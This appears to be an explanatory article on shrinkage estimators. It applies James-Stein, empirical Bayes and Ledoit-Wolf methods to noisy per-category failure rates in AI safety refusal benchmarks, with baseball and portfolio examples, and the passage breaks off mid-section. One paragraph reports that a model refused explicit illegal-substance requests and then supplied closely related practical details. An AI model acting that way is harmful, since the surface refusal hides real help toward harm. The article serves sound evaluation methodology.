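# Shrinking noisy failure rates toward a common mean in AI safety tests

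## Why failure rates from a few tests per category are unreliable

Shrinkage is a statistical method for estimating many quantities at once when there is little data on each. It replaces each estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and a common value, such as the mean of all the estimates. Statisticians have worked with the method since the 1950s, and portfolio managers use a version of it to estimate how the returns on hundreds of stocks move together. AI safety testing also has too little data for each estimate, since it produces failure rates for dozens or even hundreds of kinds of harm, often from only ten or twenty tests each.

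This type of safety test uses a list of prompts that a language model should decline, such as a request for help with fraud. Testers send each prompt to the model, and a judge (usually a second language model) marks the answer as acceptable or not. The designers sort the prompts into categories by type of harm or request and report a separate result for each category.

### Who reads the results, and how thin they are

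Developers read results by category to find out what to fix. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied their release in September 2026, gives the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the share was 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The overall rates don't show that most of this gap came from one area, illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details.

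Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat published safety evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight decisions.

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) noticed that ten earlier datasets had over three times as many tests for fraud as for self-harm. To even this out, they defined 44 categories and gave each one ten unsafe instructions, 440 in all. They then ran 56 models and recorded each model's fulfillment rate, the share of instructions for which it gave substantial help. Their main chart shows this rate for every model in every category, 2,464 cells in all. They present the fine division as a benefit to readers, who can focus on the categories that worry them and ignore those they consider permissible, such as legal advice. But a reader who does this relies on only ten answers per model in each category.

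AIR-Bench 2024 has far more categories, 314 in all, taken from government regulations and company policies. Its 5,694 prompts average about 18 per category. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* page lists 7,723 items, which would raise the average to about 25. The page also lists 66 models, up from the original 22, and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the test to separate them.

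AIR-Bench scores also reach readers outside the companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, including AIR-Bench. An evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives each model's average score and its scores in four broad domains of risk. On system and operational risks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.30. Each domain pools hundreds of prompts or more, so luck explains little of a gap that large. Luck matters more in the scores for single categories, which rest on fewer prompts.

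The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still build and use tests with this few prompts per category. *PsychoSafe* (2026) uses the 440 SORRY-Bench instructions. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes the same benchmark as 450 prompts in 45 categories, which is still ten per category. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, starts from ten prompts in each of 14 harm categories. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, has seven categories with 10 to 20 prompt pairs in each.

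### Failure rate, raw rate and error

Every category has a failure rate, *p*, which is the probability that the model gives the unwanted response to a test in that category. Testers can't observe *p* directly, so they estimate it with the raw rate, the number of failures in the category divided by the number of tests, *n*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for attack success rates, the share of attempts to provoke bad behavior that succeed. The observed share is an estimate of the underlying probability, which is what people want to compare. The paper likens this to a clinical trial, where the survival rate among enrolled patients matters mainly as evidence about future patients.

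How far the raw rate strays from *p* by chance is easy to calculate. Score each test 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. One such result has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The sampling variance of the raw rate is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*.

Sampling variance describes how much the raw failure rate would vary if testers ran the same category again with new prompts. Its square root, the standard error, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the rate. For a category with a true rate of 10% and ten tests, the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.009 and the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself.

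Bias is a different kind of error: the gap between the true rate and the average of an estimate over many repetitions. The raw rate is unbiased if the prompts are a fair sample of the category and the judge marks them correctly, but either condition can fail. The SORRY-Bench judge, a small fine-tuned model, reached 81% agreement with human markers on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. Anthropic describes the grading in its harmful-request tests as deliberately conservative, to catch a wider variety of failures, so the failure rates from those tests are probably higher than a neutral marker would produce. Adding prompts does not reduce these errors, which are the main concern of Chouldechova and colleagues. Shrinkage does not correct them either, because it addresses only sampling variance.

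Mean squared error, the expected squared distance between an estimate and the truth, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. A biased estimate can therefore have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one, provided its squared bias is smaller than the variance it removes. Suppose an analyst ignores the data and guesses 15% for a category whose true rate is 10%. The guess has no variance and a bias of 0.05, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. The raw rate from ten tests is unbiased, but its mean squared error is 0.009, more than three times as much. If the true rate were 40%, the guess would do worse than the raw rate, with a mean squared error of 0.0625 against 0.024.

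### Forty-four identical categories

A test the size of SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with ten prompts in each. If a model's true failure rate is exactly 10% in every category, the between-category variance, or how much the true rates differ between categories, is zero. The binomial distribution then gives the expected number of categories with no failures, one failure, two failures, and so on.

| Failures in ten tests | Raw rate | Probability for one category | Expected number out of 44 |
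|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 34.9% | 15.3 |
| 1 | 10% | 38.7% | 17.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 19.4% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 5.7% | 2.5 |
| 4 or more | 40% or more | 1.3% | 0.6 |

About 15 categories would show no failures at all, and about three would show 30% or more. There is a 43% chance that at least one would reach 40%. Someone who saw this table without knowing how it came about would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model was safe in a third of the categories and had a serious problem in three.

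More prompts per category make each failure rate more precise, but with more categories, more of them will have extreme rates by chance. With 18 prompts in each of AIR-Bench's 314 categories and a true failure rate of 10% in every category, the standard error falls to about 7 percentage points. Even so, about 47 categories would have no failures, and about nine would have five or more, a raw rate of at least 28%.

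### The top and the bottom of the table

Readers look first at the top and bottom of a table sorted by failure rate, because a developer will want to work on the worst category and a company will want to mention the best ones. But chance has distorted these entries most. A category can reach the top through a high true rate, bad luck or both, so the categories there tend to have had bad luck. In the example of the 44 categories, luck is the whole explanation. If testers wrote ten new prompts for each of the three worst categories, they should expect a failure rate of about 10% in each. A developer who had adjusted the model in the meantime might wrongly credit the adjustment for the drop.

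Luck can also hide a problem. A category with a true failure rate of 30% will show one failure or none in ten tests about 15% of the time. About one time in five, it will show no more failures than a category with a true rate of 10% that is also tested ten times. Xie and colleagues report that in 41 of their 44 categories at least one model refused every instruction, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they tested 56 models. Even if every model had a true fulfillment rate of 30% in a given category, the chance that at least one would refuse all ten instructions would be about 80%, assuming the models' results were independent.

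People have acted on tables like this before. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, points out that the US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest are both mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West. Both groups have few inhabitants. In a county of 100 people, no cancer deaths means a rate among the lowest in the country and a single death means one of the highest. Similarly, small schools were over-represented among those with the best test scores, so the Gates Foundation and others backed a movement to break up large schools, on which Wainer says they spent more than a billion dollars. In data on 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, small schools were over-represented among the 50 with the highest fifth-grade scores, but even more so among the 50 with the lowest.

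A reader of the cancer map can look up each county's population and discount the rates from small counties. This doesn't work for SORRY-Bench, because all its categories are equally small. Where category sizes differ, the smallest categories should tend to have the most extreme rates, as the smallest counties do. *SomaliBench Eval* has ten prompt pairs each for privacy and self-harm and 20 for harmful instructions. If the true failure rate were 10% in every category, a category with ten prompts would show a rate of 30% or more about 7% of the time, and a category with 20 prompts only about 1% of the time.

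None of this means that differences between categories are never real. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares four categories of harmful content in prompts and in the answers to them. On escalation, where the answer is more harmful than the prompt, the uncertainty intervals for the categories overlapped so much that the data could not support a ranking. On persistence, where the harmful content carries over from prompt to answer, sexual content stood clearly above the other three, by roughly 14 to 18 points. (How much the SORRY-Bench categories really differ is a question for a later section.)

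More prompts would solve the problem, but slowly, because the standard error falls only with the square root of their number. At a true failure rate of 10%, a standard error of 3 percentage points requires 100 prompts per category, or 4,400 for 44 categories. A standard error of 1 point requires 900 per category, or 39,600 in total. Good prompts are also scarce. Xie and colleagues pooled the earlier datasets, but many categories still had too few usable instructions, so they wrote new ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, some categories reached ten prompts only by adding prompts from real chat logs.

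Rewording existing prompts takes less work than writing new ones but adds less information. SORRY-Bench comes with 8,800 variants of its 440 instructions, in forms such as slang, other languages and code, but the twenty variants of each instruction are not independent tests. Kaur gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sampling variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ when prompts come in families of *m* and results within a family have correlation ρ. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so ten related prompts provide about as much information as five unrelated ones.

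In the example of the 44 categories, testers could improve the estimate for each category by using the results they already have from the others. The mean of all 440 results has a standard error of about 1.4 points, against 9.5 for any single category, so an analyst who reported that mean for every category would be far closer to the truth than one who reported the raw rates. Wainer cites an old rule, Kelley's equation, by which the best estimate of a true value is the observed value moved toward the mean of its group. But real categories are not identical, and moving estimates toward the mean lowers the estimate for a dangerous category as well as for those that had high failure rates by chance. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, found a related problem in maps of county averages. Raw figures put too many sparsely sampled counties at the extremes,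 while shrunken figures make those counties look too much alike, so that one with a truly high level seldom stands out. The analyst therefore has to decide how much weight to give the other categories and which errors to accept in exchange.

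## Shrinking many means at once: James, Stein and expected returns

The statistician Charles Stein studied the case in which an analyst has one noisy measurement of each of several unknown means. The measurements are independent and normally distributed, with the same known variance. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement. Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* that with three or more means, another rule has a smaller expected sum of squared errors, whatever the true means are. With one or two means, no other rule can do this.

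The means don't need to be related. They could be the price of wheat, the height of a bridge and the temperature of a lake, rescaled so that the noise is the same in each. Stein had believed the obvious rule must be unbeatable, and he thanked the statisticians John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to change his mind.

### Why raw estimates are too spread out

Write θᵢ for a true mean, *y*ᵢ for its raw estimate, σ² for the sampling variance and *K* for the number of means. The analyst picks a target *m* before seeing the data and adds up the squared distances of the raw estimates from it:

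*S* = Σ(*y*ᵢ − *m*)².

Each raw estimate is the truth plus an error. An error is as likely to point toward the target as away from it, but its square adds to the total either way. On average, therefore,

*S* = Σ(θᵢ − *m*)² + *K*σ².

On average, the raw estimates lie farther from the target than the true means do. Noise adds an average of *K*σ² to *S*, which the analyst can calculate because *K* and σ² are known. If there are ten means, the sampling variance is 1 and *S* is 20, then about 10 of the 20 is noise, so *D*, the sum of the squared distances of the true means from the target, is about 10.

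The next step is to choose the shrinkage weight *w*, the share of each estimate that comes from the target. For a fixed weight, the expected sum of squared errors is

(1 − *w*)²*K*σ² + *w*²*D*.

The first term is the sampling variance that remains after shrinkage, and the second is the squared bias that shrinkage adds. A little shrinkage always helps: near *w* = 0 the first term falls in proportion to *w*, while the second grows only with its square. The sum is smallest when

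*w* = *K*σ² / (*K*σ² + *D*).

In the example, the best weight is 10/20, or one half. The expected sum of squared errors is then 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, compared with 10 for the raw estimates.

One could instead shrink the estimates just until their spread matches that of the true means. In the example, this takes a weight of about 0.29 and gives an expected error of 5.9. Minimizing the error requires more shrinkage, which leaves the estimates less spread out than the true means. Gelman and Price's shrunken county maps looked too uniform for the same reason.

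### The James-Stein estimator

The analyst doesn't know *D*. But *K*σ² + *D* is the average value of *S*, which the analyst can calculate from the data, so *K*σ²/*S* is a natural guess at the best weight. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, published a rule that differs from this guess only in having *K* − 2 in place of *K*:

estimate of θᵢ = *w* *m* + (1 − *w*) *y*ᵢ, with *w* = (*K* − 2)σ² / *S*.

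The 2 in *K* − 2 corrects for chance variation in *S*. Because *S* is sometimes unusually small, dividing by it gives a result that is too large on average. If all the true means equal the target, the average of σ²/*S* is exactly 1/(*K* − 2), so the weight averages 1, as it should. With two means, the weight is zero and nothing shrinks, which matches Stein's finding that shrinking improves the estimates only when there are at least three means.

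James and Stein also derived an exact formula for the expected error. When every true mean equals the target, the sum of squared errors averages 2σ², however many means there are, compared with *K*σ² for the raw estimates. As the true means move away from the target, the error rises toward *K*σ² but never reaches it. With ten means, a sampling variance of 1 and *D* equal to 10, the formula gives 6.2, compared with 10 for the raw estimates and 5 for an analyst who knew the best weight in advance.

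A poor target therefore does little damage. If *m* is far from all the means, *S* is large, the weight is close to zero and the estimates hardly move. When *S* happens to be very small, the weight can exceed 1 and push estimates past the target. Capping the weight at 1 prevents this and lowers the expected error further.

The theorem concerns the expected sum of squared errors over all the means, so the estimates of some individual means can get worse, and Stein pointed out that some must. It also requires knowing σ² from a source other than the *K* measurements. If the measurements are the only evidence about the noise, the analyst can't tell how much of their spread is noise, and Stein noted that no rule then beats the raw estimates everywhere. James and Stein gave a version for an analyst who estimates σ² from separate data. They also stated that, under mild conditions, the raw estimates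 can still be beaten when the measurements are not normal, but they had no explicit formula for that case that they would seriously recommend.

In practice there is often no natural value to pick as a fixed target. The statistician Dennis Lindley suggested using the mean of the raw estimates, *ȳ*. The analyst then measures spread around that mean, *V* = Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)², and the weight becomes

*w* = (*K* − 3)σ² / *V*.

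The constant drops from *K* − 2 to *K* − 3 because the analyst has already used the data to estimate the target. Noise now adds only (*K* − 1)σ² to the spread, and the method needs at least four means.

### Eighteen baseball players

More than a decade later, few people were using the method. Tukey told a 1972 meeting that it would save no more than 10% in practical situations. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, replied by testing the method where they could check its estimates.

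Efron and Morris took 18 major league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and used those results to predict each player's batting average for the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of official attempts that end in a hit, so it has the same form as a raw failure rate. They wanted at least one extreme player, so they built the sample around Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 attempts on the same date as Clemente or a week later.

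The James-Stein formula requires the same sampling variance for every player, but the sampling variance of a proportion depends on the true proportion. Efron and Morris therefore converted each average *y* to √45 × arcsin(2*y* − 1), a scale on which the sampling variance is close to 1 for any plausible true average. On that scale, *V* was about 19, whereas luck alone would have produced about 17 if all 18 players had been equally good. Nearly all the apparent differences between the players could have been luck, so the shrinkage weight was high, at 15/19, or 0.79.

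| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the converted scale, the squared errors of the raw averages totaled 17.56 and those of the shrunken estimates 5.01, a reduction of about 70%. Shrinkage brought the estimate closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. The exceptions were Clemente, Rodriguez and Ron Swoboda. Clemente's raw average was 54 thousandths too high and his shrunken estimate 56 too low, so shrinkage made his estimate only slightly less accurate. But for anyone trying to find the best hitter, it also cut his lead over Robinson from 22 thousandths to four.

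The shrunken estimates run only from .239 to .290, while the averages for the rest of the season run from .200 to .346. Those later averages also contain some luck, especially for Alvis, who batted only 70 more times. Efron and Morris point out that this luck adds to the error of every method and so makes shrinkage look worse than it was. But they put together only one set of 18 players, to illustrate the method, though they say they tried no other examples before choosing the ones in the paper.

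### The same formula from a prior

Efron and Morris also derived the formula by a different route, which explains when shrinkage will help a lot. Suppose that the true means themselves come from a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance τ². In a safety test, τ² would be the between-category variance. If the analyst knew *m* and τ², this distribution would serve as a prior, a description of what the means are likely to be before any measurement. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of θᵢ after seeing *y*ᵢ is a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the prior mean is

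*w* = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

The weight on the common mean is the sampling variance divided by the total variance of the raw estimates. It is near zero if the categories differ much more than chance would make them, so each estimate stays close to its own data, and near 1 if the true means are nearly identical.

The analyst doesn't know τ², but can estimate it from the spread of all the raw estimates. Under this model, (*K* − 3)/*V* is an unbiased estimate of 1/(σ² + τ²), and multiplying it by σ² gives the James-Stein weight again. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the prior comes from the data. In the baseball example, the estimate of τ² is 0.26, about a quarter of the sampling variance. In batting averages, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about .034 for the players' true abilities, compared with .066 for luck in 45 attempts.

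Stein's theorem requires no prior and holds for any set of true means, but the guaranteed gain may be tiny if the means are unrelated. The empirical Bayes argument implies a large gain, but only if it makes sense to treat the means as draws from one distribution whose spread is small compared with the noise.

The method also handles estimates that rest on different amounts of data. Efron and Morris applied it to blood tests for the infection toxoplasmosis from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The two cities with the highest raw rates stood 29% and 21% above the level expected for their residents' ages, with standard errors of 30 and 4 percentage points. The first city's weight on the common mean was 0.88, so its estimate fell to 3.5%. The second city's weight was 0.10, so its estimate fell only to 19%. Shrinkage reversed their order. This can't happen with equal sample sizes, because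 every estimate then moves the same fraction of the way to the mean.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) use both James-Stein and empirical Bayes as baselines for measuring how well an AI system works for small groups of people. Only six of the 5,000 patients in one of their datasets were female, Hispanic and over 80.

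### Shrinking expected returns

Investors have a similar problem. To use Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory, an investor needs the expected return of every asset and a covariance matrix, which is a table of how much each return varies and how the returns move together. Investors usually estimate both from past prices, but expected returns are much harder to estimate.

Suppose a stock has an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) of 20%. After ten years, the standard error of its average return is 20/√10, or 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the expected return. Switching from monthly to daily prices doesn't make this average more precise, because the growth of an investment over ten years depends only on the first price and the last. Daily prices do give more precise estimates of volatility and covariances. If returns are independent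 and normal, the standard error of the volatility is about 1.3 points with 120 monthly returns and 0.3 with 2,500 daily ones.

Optimization then magnifies the errors. In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) describe two assets, each with an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, whose returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, Markowitz's formula puts 635% of the money in the first asset and minus 535% in the second, which the investor borrows and sells.

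The economist Philippe Jorion treated this as Stein's problem. His *Bayes-Stein Estimation for Portfolio Analysis* (1986) shrinks the average past return of each asset toward a common target, the average return of the minimum-variance portfolio. This is the mix of assets with the lowest variance, and an investor can find it from the covariance matrix without estimating any expected return. If all the assets did have the same expected return, the average return of that portfolio would also be the most precise weighted average of the data from which to estimate it. With *K* assets and *T* months of data, Jorion's weight on the target is

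*w* = (*K* + 2) / (*K* + 2 + *T*d²),

where d² is the squared distance between the average returns and the target, after allowing for the assets' variances and correlations. The product *T*d² plays the part that *V*/σ² played for the baseball players: it is the observed spread in units of sampling noise.

Jorion reported significant gains in simulations, and Herold and Maurer, in *Portfolio choice and estimation risk*, describe the method as probably the most popular Bayesian estimator for the purpose. It did less well on real returns. DeMiguel and colleagues tested 14 portfolio methods on seven sets of monthly returns, each time estimating from the previous 120 months and recording the next month's return. They compared these methods with equal weighting, which puts the same amount in every asset and ignores the data. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the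 risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation.

For sectors of the S&P 500, Markowitz's formula had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 in hindsight but only 0.08 on new data, while equal weighting had 0.19. Jorion's method was only slightly better than using the raw averages. It had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weighting on every dataset except one with three assets, where its lead could easily have been due to chance. None of the 14 methods in the published version of the paper, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), consistently beat equal weighting. With 25 assets, Markowitz's formula and its extensions would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do so, according to the paper's calculations. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison and found that equal weighting was still hard to beat.

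Stein's theorem is about squared errors, so these results don't contradict it. A portfolio can do badly even when its inputs have improved, because the optimizer takes large positions based on whatever differences remain between the estimates. Jorion's formula also shrinks fairly little. If every asset had the same expected return, *T*d² would be about *K* − 1 by chance alone. The James-Stein weight would then be close to 1, but Jorion's would be only about one half. In DeMiguel and colleagues' datasets, Jorion's weight ranged from 0.31 to 0.66, and they concluded that the method still relied too much on the average past returns. The minimum-variance portfolio, which corresponds to a weight of 1 on the target, ranked ahead of Jorion's method on the Sharpe ratio. Frahm (2010) derived the expected losses of five estimators of expected returns, including James-Stein and Bayes-Stein, and likewise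 concluded that it is often better not to estimate the parameters at all.

Someone reading a table of failure rates is in a position closer to that of Efron and Morris, because the estimates don't pass through an optimizer before they are used. But a developer who puts all the available effort into the one or two worst categories is making a concentrated bet much like an optimizer's, so errors at the top of the table matter more than their share of the sum of squared errors.

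More recent evidence supports the same conclusion for portfolios. In *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance*, Yadav, Sharma and Mehra (2026) combined five estimators of expected returns with up to eleven estimators of the covariance matrix. They tested the combinations on daily stock prices from 2012 to 2024 in six markets, ranging from 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index to 1,451 in Japan's TOPIX. They also included minimum-variance portfolios, which use no expected returns, and ranked all the portfolios separately for balanced, return-seeking and cautious investors.

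That makes 18 pairings of a market with a type of investor, and the best portfolio never used shrunken expected returns. In 13 cases it was a minimum-variance portfolio, and in the other five it used plain average returns. Plain averages may have done well for return-seeking investors partly because the study included only companies that were still in each index in June 2024. That leaves out firms that did well for a while and then failed, the ones most likely to hurt an investor who trusts past returns.

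Shrinking the covariance matrix was more successful. The most reliable choice across markets was a minimum-variance portfolio that used a type of shrunken covariance matrix developed by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf. Ledoit and Wolf (2003) trace the technique to Stein's 1956 paper, and they too use the data to estimate how much weight to give the target.

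## Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage of a covariance matrix

Covariance measures how much the returns of two stocks move together. An investor estimates it from past monthly returns. For each month, the investor subtracts each stock's average return from its return that month and multiplies the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products over all the months. It is positive if the two stocks tend to beat their averages in the same months. Dividing it by the product of the two volatilities gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. A stock's covariance with itself is its variance.

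The covariance matrix has one row and one column for each stock, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. A portfolio's variance is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the fraction of the money in its row's stock and the fraction in its column's stock. The covariance of A with B is the same as that of B with A, so *N* stocks have *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1)/2 distinct covariances. The total is *N*(*N* + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 465 for 30 stocks and 125,250 for 500.

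Each entry of a covariance matrix is easier to estimate than an expected return, but there are far more entries. Sixty months of returns on 500 stocks give only 30,000 numbers. Ledoit and Wolf (2020) point out in *The Power of (Non-)Linear Shrinking*, a review of their own work, that when there are about as many entries as data points, one cannot expect to estimate every entry accurately without restrictive assumptions.

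The sample covariance matrix, computed directly from past returns, therefore has the same weakness as a table of raw failure rates. Its entries are right on average, but chance accounts for much of the size of the extreme ones. Suppose every pair among 500 stocks had a true correlation of 0.3. With 60 months of normally distributed returns, each sample correlation would have a standard error of about 0.12. Among the 124,750 pairs, the highest sample correlation would be around 0.7 and the lowest around −0.25.

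### Error-maximization

Portfolio software always acts on the extreme entries of the matrix. Michaud (1989) wrote in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the major problem with Markowitz's method is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. *Efficient Asset Management* (Michaud, 1998) explains that the optimizer puts too much money in securities with high estimated returns, low estimated variances and negative estimated correlations, and these are the estimates most likely to be badly wrong.

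The errors don't cancel out, because the optimizer buys more of a stock whose risk the matrix understates and less of one whose risk it overstates. Suppose an investor wants the lowest-variance portfolio of 30 stocks and estimates the matrix from 60 months of independent, normally distributed returns. With no limit on short positions (bets against a stock), the chosen portfolio will on average appear to have about half the variance of the best possible one, but its true variance will be about twice that of the best possible one. Its volatility will therefore be roughly double the matrix's estimate.

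When there are more stocks than months of returns, the sample covariance matrix makes some portfolios look riskless. With 500 stocks and 60 months, for example, some mixes of the stocks will have earned exactly the same return every month, so their sample variance is zero. The matrix also has no inverse, so Markowitz's formula, which requires one, can't be used.

Michaud reports a 1981 simulation in which J. D. Jobson and Bob Korkie treated the historical figures for 20 stocks as the true values, generated 60 months of artificial returns from them, optimized portfolios on those returns and evaluated the portfolios using the true values. The optimized portfolios had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.08, compared with 0.27 for equal weighting and 0.32 for the best possible portfolio. When Michaud repeated the exercise with eight asset classes, the optimized portfolios fell less far short of the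 best possible ratio of 0.25, averaging 0.13 with 60 months of data and 0.20 with 216. Both simulations allowed unlimited short positions, which makes errors more harmful. They also included errors in the expected returns, which Michaud suspects do more harm than errors in the risk estimates, so the figures don't isolate the harm from errors in the covariance matrix.

### A weighted average of two matrices

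Ledoit and Wolf (2003), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, a working paper, propose replacing the sample matrix *S* with

δ*F* + (1 − δ)*S*.

Here *F* is the target, a much simpler matrix estimated from the same returns, and δ is the shrinkage weight. Ledoit and Wolf's target assumes that all pairs of stocks have the same correlation, estimated as the average of the sample correlations. It uses the sample variance for each stock, so for 500 stocks it needs only 501 numbers, the 500 variances and the shared correlation.

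Since *F* and *S* have the same variances, shrinkage changes only the correlations, moving each the same fraction of the way to the average. If the average correlation is 0.3 and the weight is 0.6, a sample correlation of 0.7 becomes 0.46 and one of −0.1 becomes 0.14.

Ledoit and Wolf choose the weight that minimizes the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true matrix. They use the squared Frobenius distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Stein used the same sum of squared errors for means. Earlier shrinkage methods for covariance matrices used an error measure that required the inverse of the matrix, so they failed when there were at least as many stocks as months.

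Write *s*ᵢⱼ for an entry of the sample matrix, *f*ᵢⱼ for the same entry of the target and σᵢⱼ for the true covariance. Write φᵢⱼ for the value that *f*ᵢⱼ would settle on with unlimited data. If the sample entry is unbiased and the target entry averages φᵢⱼ, the bias of their weighted average is δ(φᵢⱼ − σᵢⱼ). Adding the variance to the squared bias and summing over all entries gives the expected loss:

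Σ [ δ² Var(*f*ᵢⱼ) + (1 − δ)² Var(*s*ᵢⱼ) + 2δ(1 − δ) Cov(*f*ᵢⱼ, *s*ᵢⱼ) + δ²(φᵢⱼ − σᵢⱼ)² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives the best weight:

δ = Σ [ Var(*s*ᵢⱼ) − Cov(*f*ᵢⱼ, *s*ᵢⱼ) ] / Σ [ Var(*f*ᵢⱼ − *s*ᵢⱼ) + (φᵢⱼ − σᵢⱼ)² ].

With a fixed target, the variance and covariances of *f*ᵢⱼ are zero. The formula then reduces to the noise divided by the sum of the noise and the squared distance from the target, as it did for means.

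All the variances and covariances in this formula shrink in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of months, while the gap between φᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼ stays put. With enough months, the first term in the denominator becomes negligible and the weight is approximately

δ = (π − ρ) / (γ*T*).

The term π (a label here, not the number 3.14) measures the noise in the sample matrix. It is *T* times the sampling variance of each entry, summed over all entries. Analysts can estimate π from the sample alone, because each covariance is an average of monthly products, and the variation in those products from month to month shows how precise the average is. The target gets more weight when the sample matrix is noisier.

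The term ρ is the noise that the sample matrix shares with the target (a sum of covariances, not a correlation). They share noise because both are computed from the same returns, so an unusual month can distort them in the same direction. To that extent the target adds no independent information, and the formula reduces its weight. If the target were a copy of the sample matrix, ρ would equal π and the weight would be zero. The target's diagonal variances are copied from the sample matrix, so they cancel out of π − ρ. Lindley's version of the James-Stein rule makes a similar allowance for a target estimated from the data. The journal article *Improved estimation of the covariance matrix of stock returns* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2003) derives the formula in full and describes ρ as new in covariance estimation. Without ρ, all the weights in the article's data would have been well above 1.

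The last term, γ, measures how wrong the target is by summing the squared differences between the target and the true matrix that would remain even with unlimited data. A more realistic target therefore gets more weight. Because *T* is in the denominator, the target's weight falls as the data accumulate.

Taken literally, the short formula would shrink too much with only 60 months of data, because it leaves noise out of the denominator. Ledoit and Wolf largely correct for this in practice by estimating γ as the squared distance between *F* and *S* calculated from the data, which already includes the noise. They also keep the weight between 0 and 1. For stocks of equal volatility whose true correlations vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 60 months of data give a weight of about 0.6.

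### Tests on stock returns

In the working paper, Ledoit and Wolf tested the method by simulating a fund manager trying to beat an index. For each of the 239 months from February 1983 to December 2002, they built an index of the largest US stocks and estimated the covariance matrix from the previous 60 months. They created the manager's forecasts by adding random noise to the returns the stocks went on to earn. An optimizer then searched for the portfolio with the least risk relative to the index among those expected to beat the index by 3 percentage points a year. The portfolio could not include short sales or have more than 10% of its money in one stock.

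Their main measure was the information ratio, which is the average return above the index divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The table gives yearly figures, averaged over 50 sets of random forecasts.

| Stocks | Information ratio, sample matrix | Information ratio, shrunken matrix | Standard deviation of excess return, sample matrix | Standard deviation of excess return, shrunken matrix |
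|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.24 | 2.26% | 2.03% |
| 50 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 2.44% | 1.95% |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 2.93% | 2.06% |
| 225 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 6.45% | 4.97% |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 8.53% | 5.77% |

Shrinkage raised the information ratio by 28% with 30 stocks and by roughly half with the larger indexes. With 500 stocks, the whole gain came from lower risk, because the average excess return fell from 1.92% to 1.82%. Shrinkage also reduced trading at every index size.

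The levels of these ratios mean little, because Ledoit and Wolf chose how skilled the manager would be. The comparison between the two columns is more informative, but all 50 repetitions used the same 20 years of market history. The sample matrix was also a weak baseline, since investors seldom use it without modification, as Ledoit and Wolf concede in the journal article. In the published version of the test, they added two stronger methods: shrinkage toward a different target and a model with five statistical factors. All three methods beat the sample matrix, but Ledoit and Wolf report no clear winner among them in their 2020 review. The test is therefore good evidence for simplifying a noisy matrix, but weaker evidence for this particular method.

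In the journal article's test, the target was William Sharpe's single-index model, in which two stocks move together only because both respond to the market. Each August from 1972 to 1994, Ledoit and Wolf estimated the covariance matrix from ten years of monthly returns on 909 to 1,314 stocks. They then formed the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance, which required no invented forecasts, and held it for a year.

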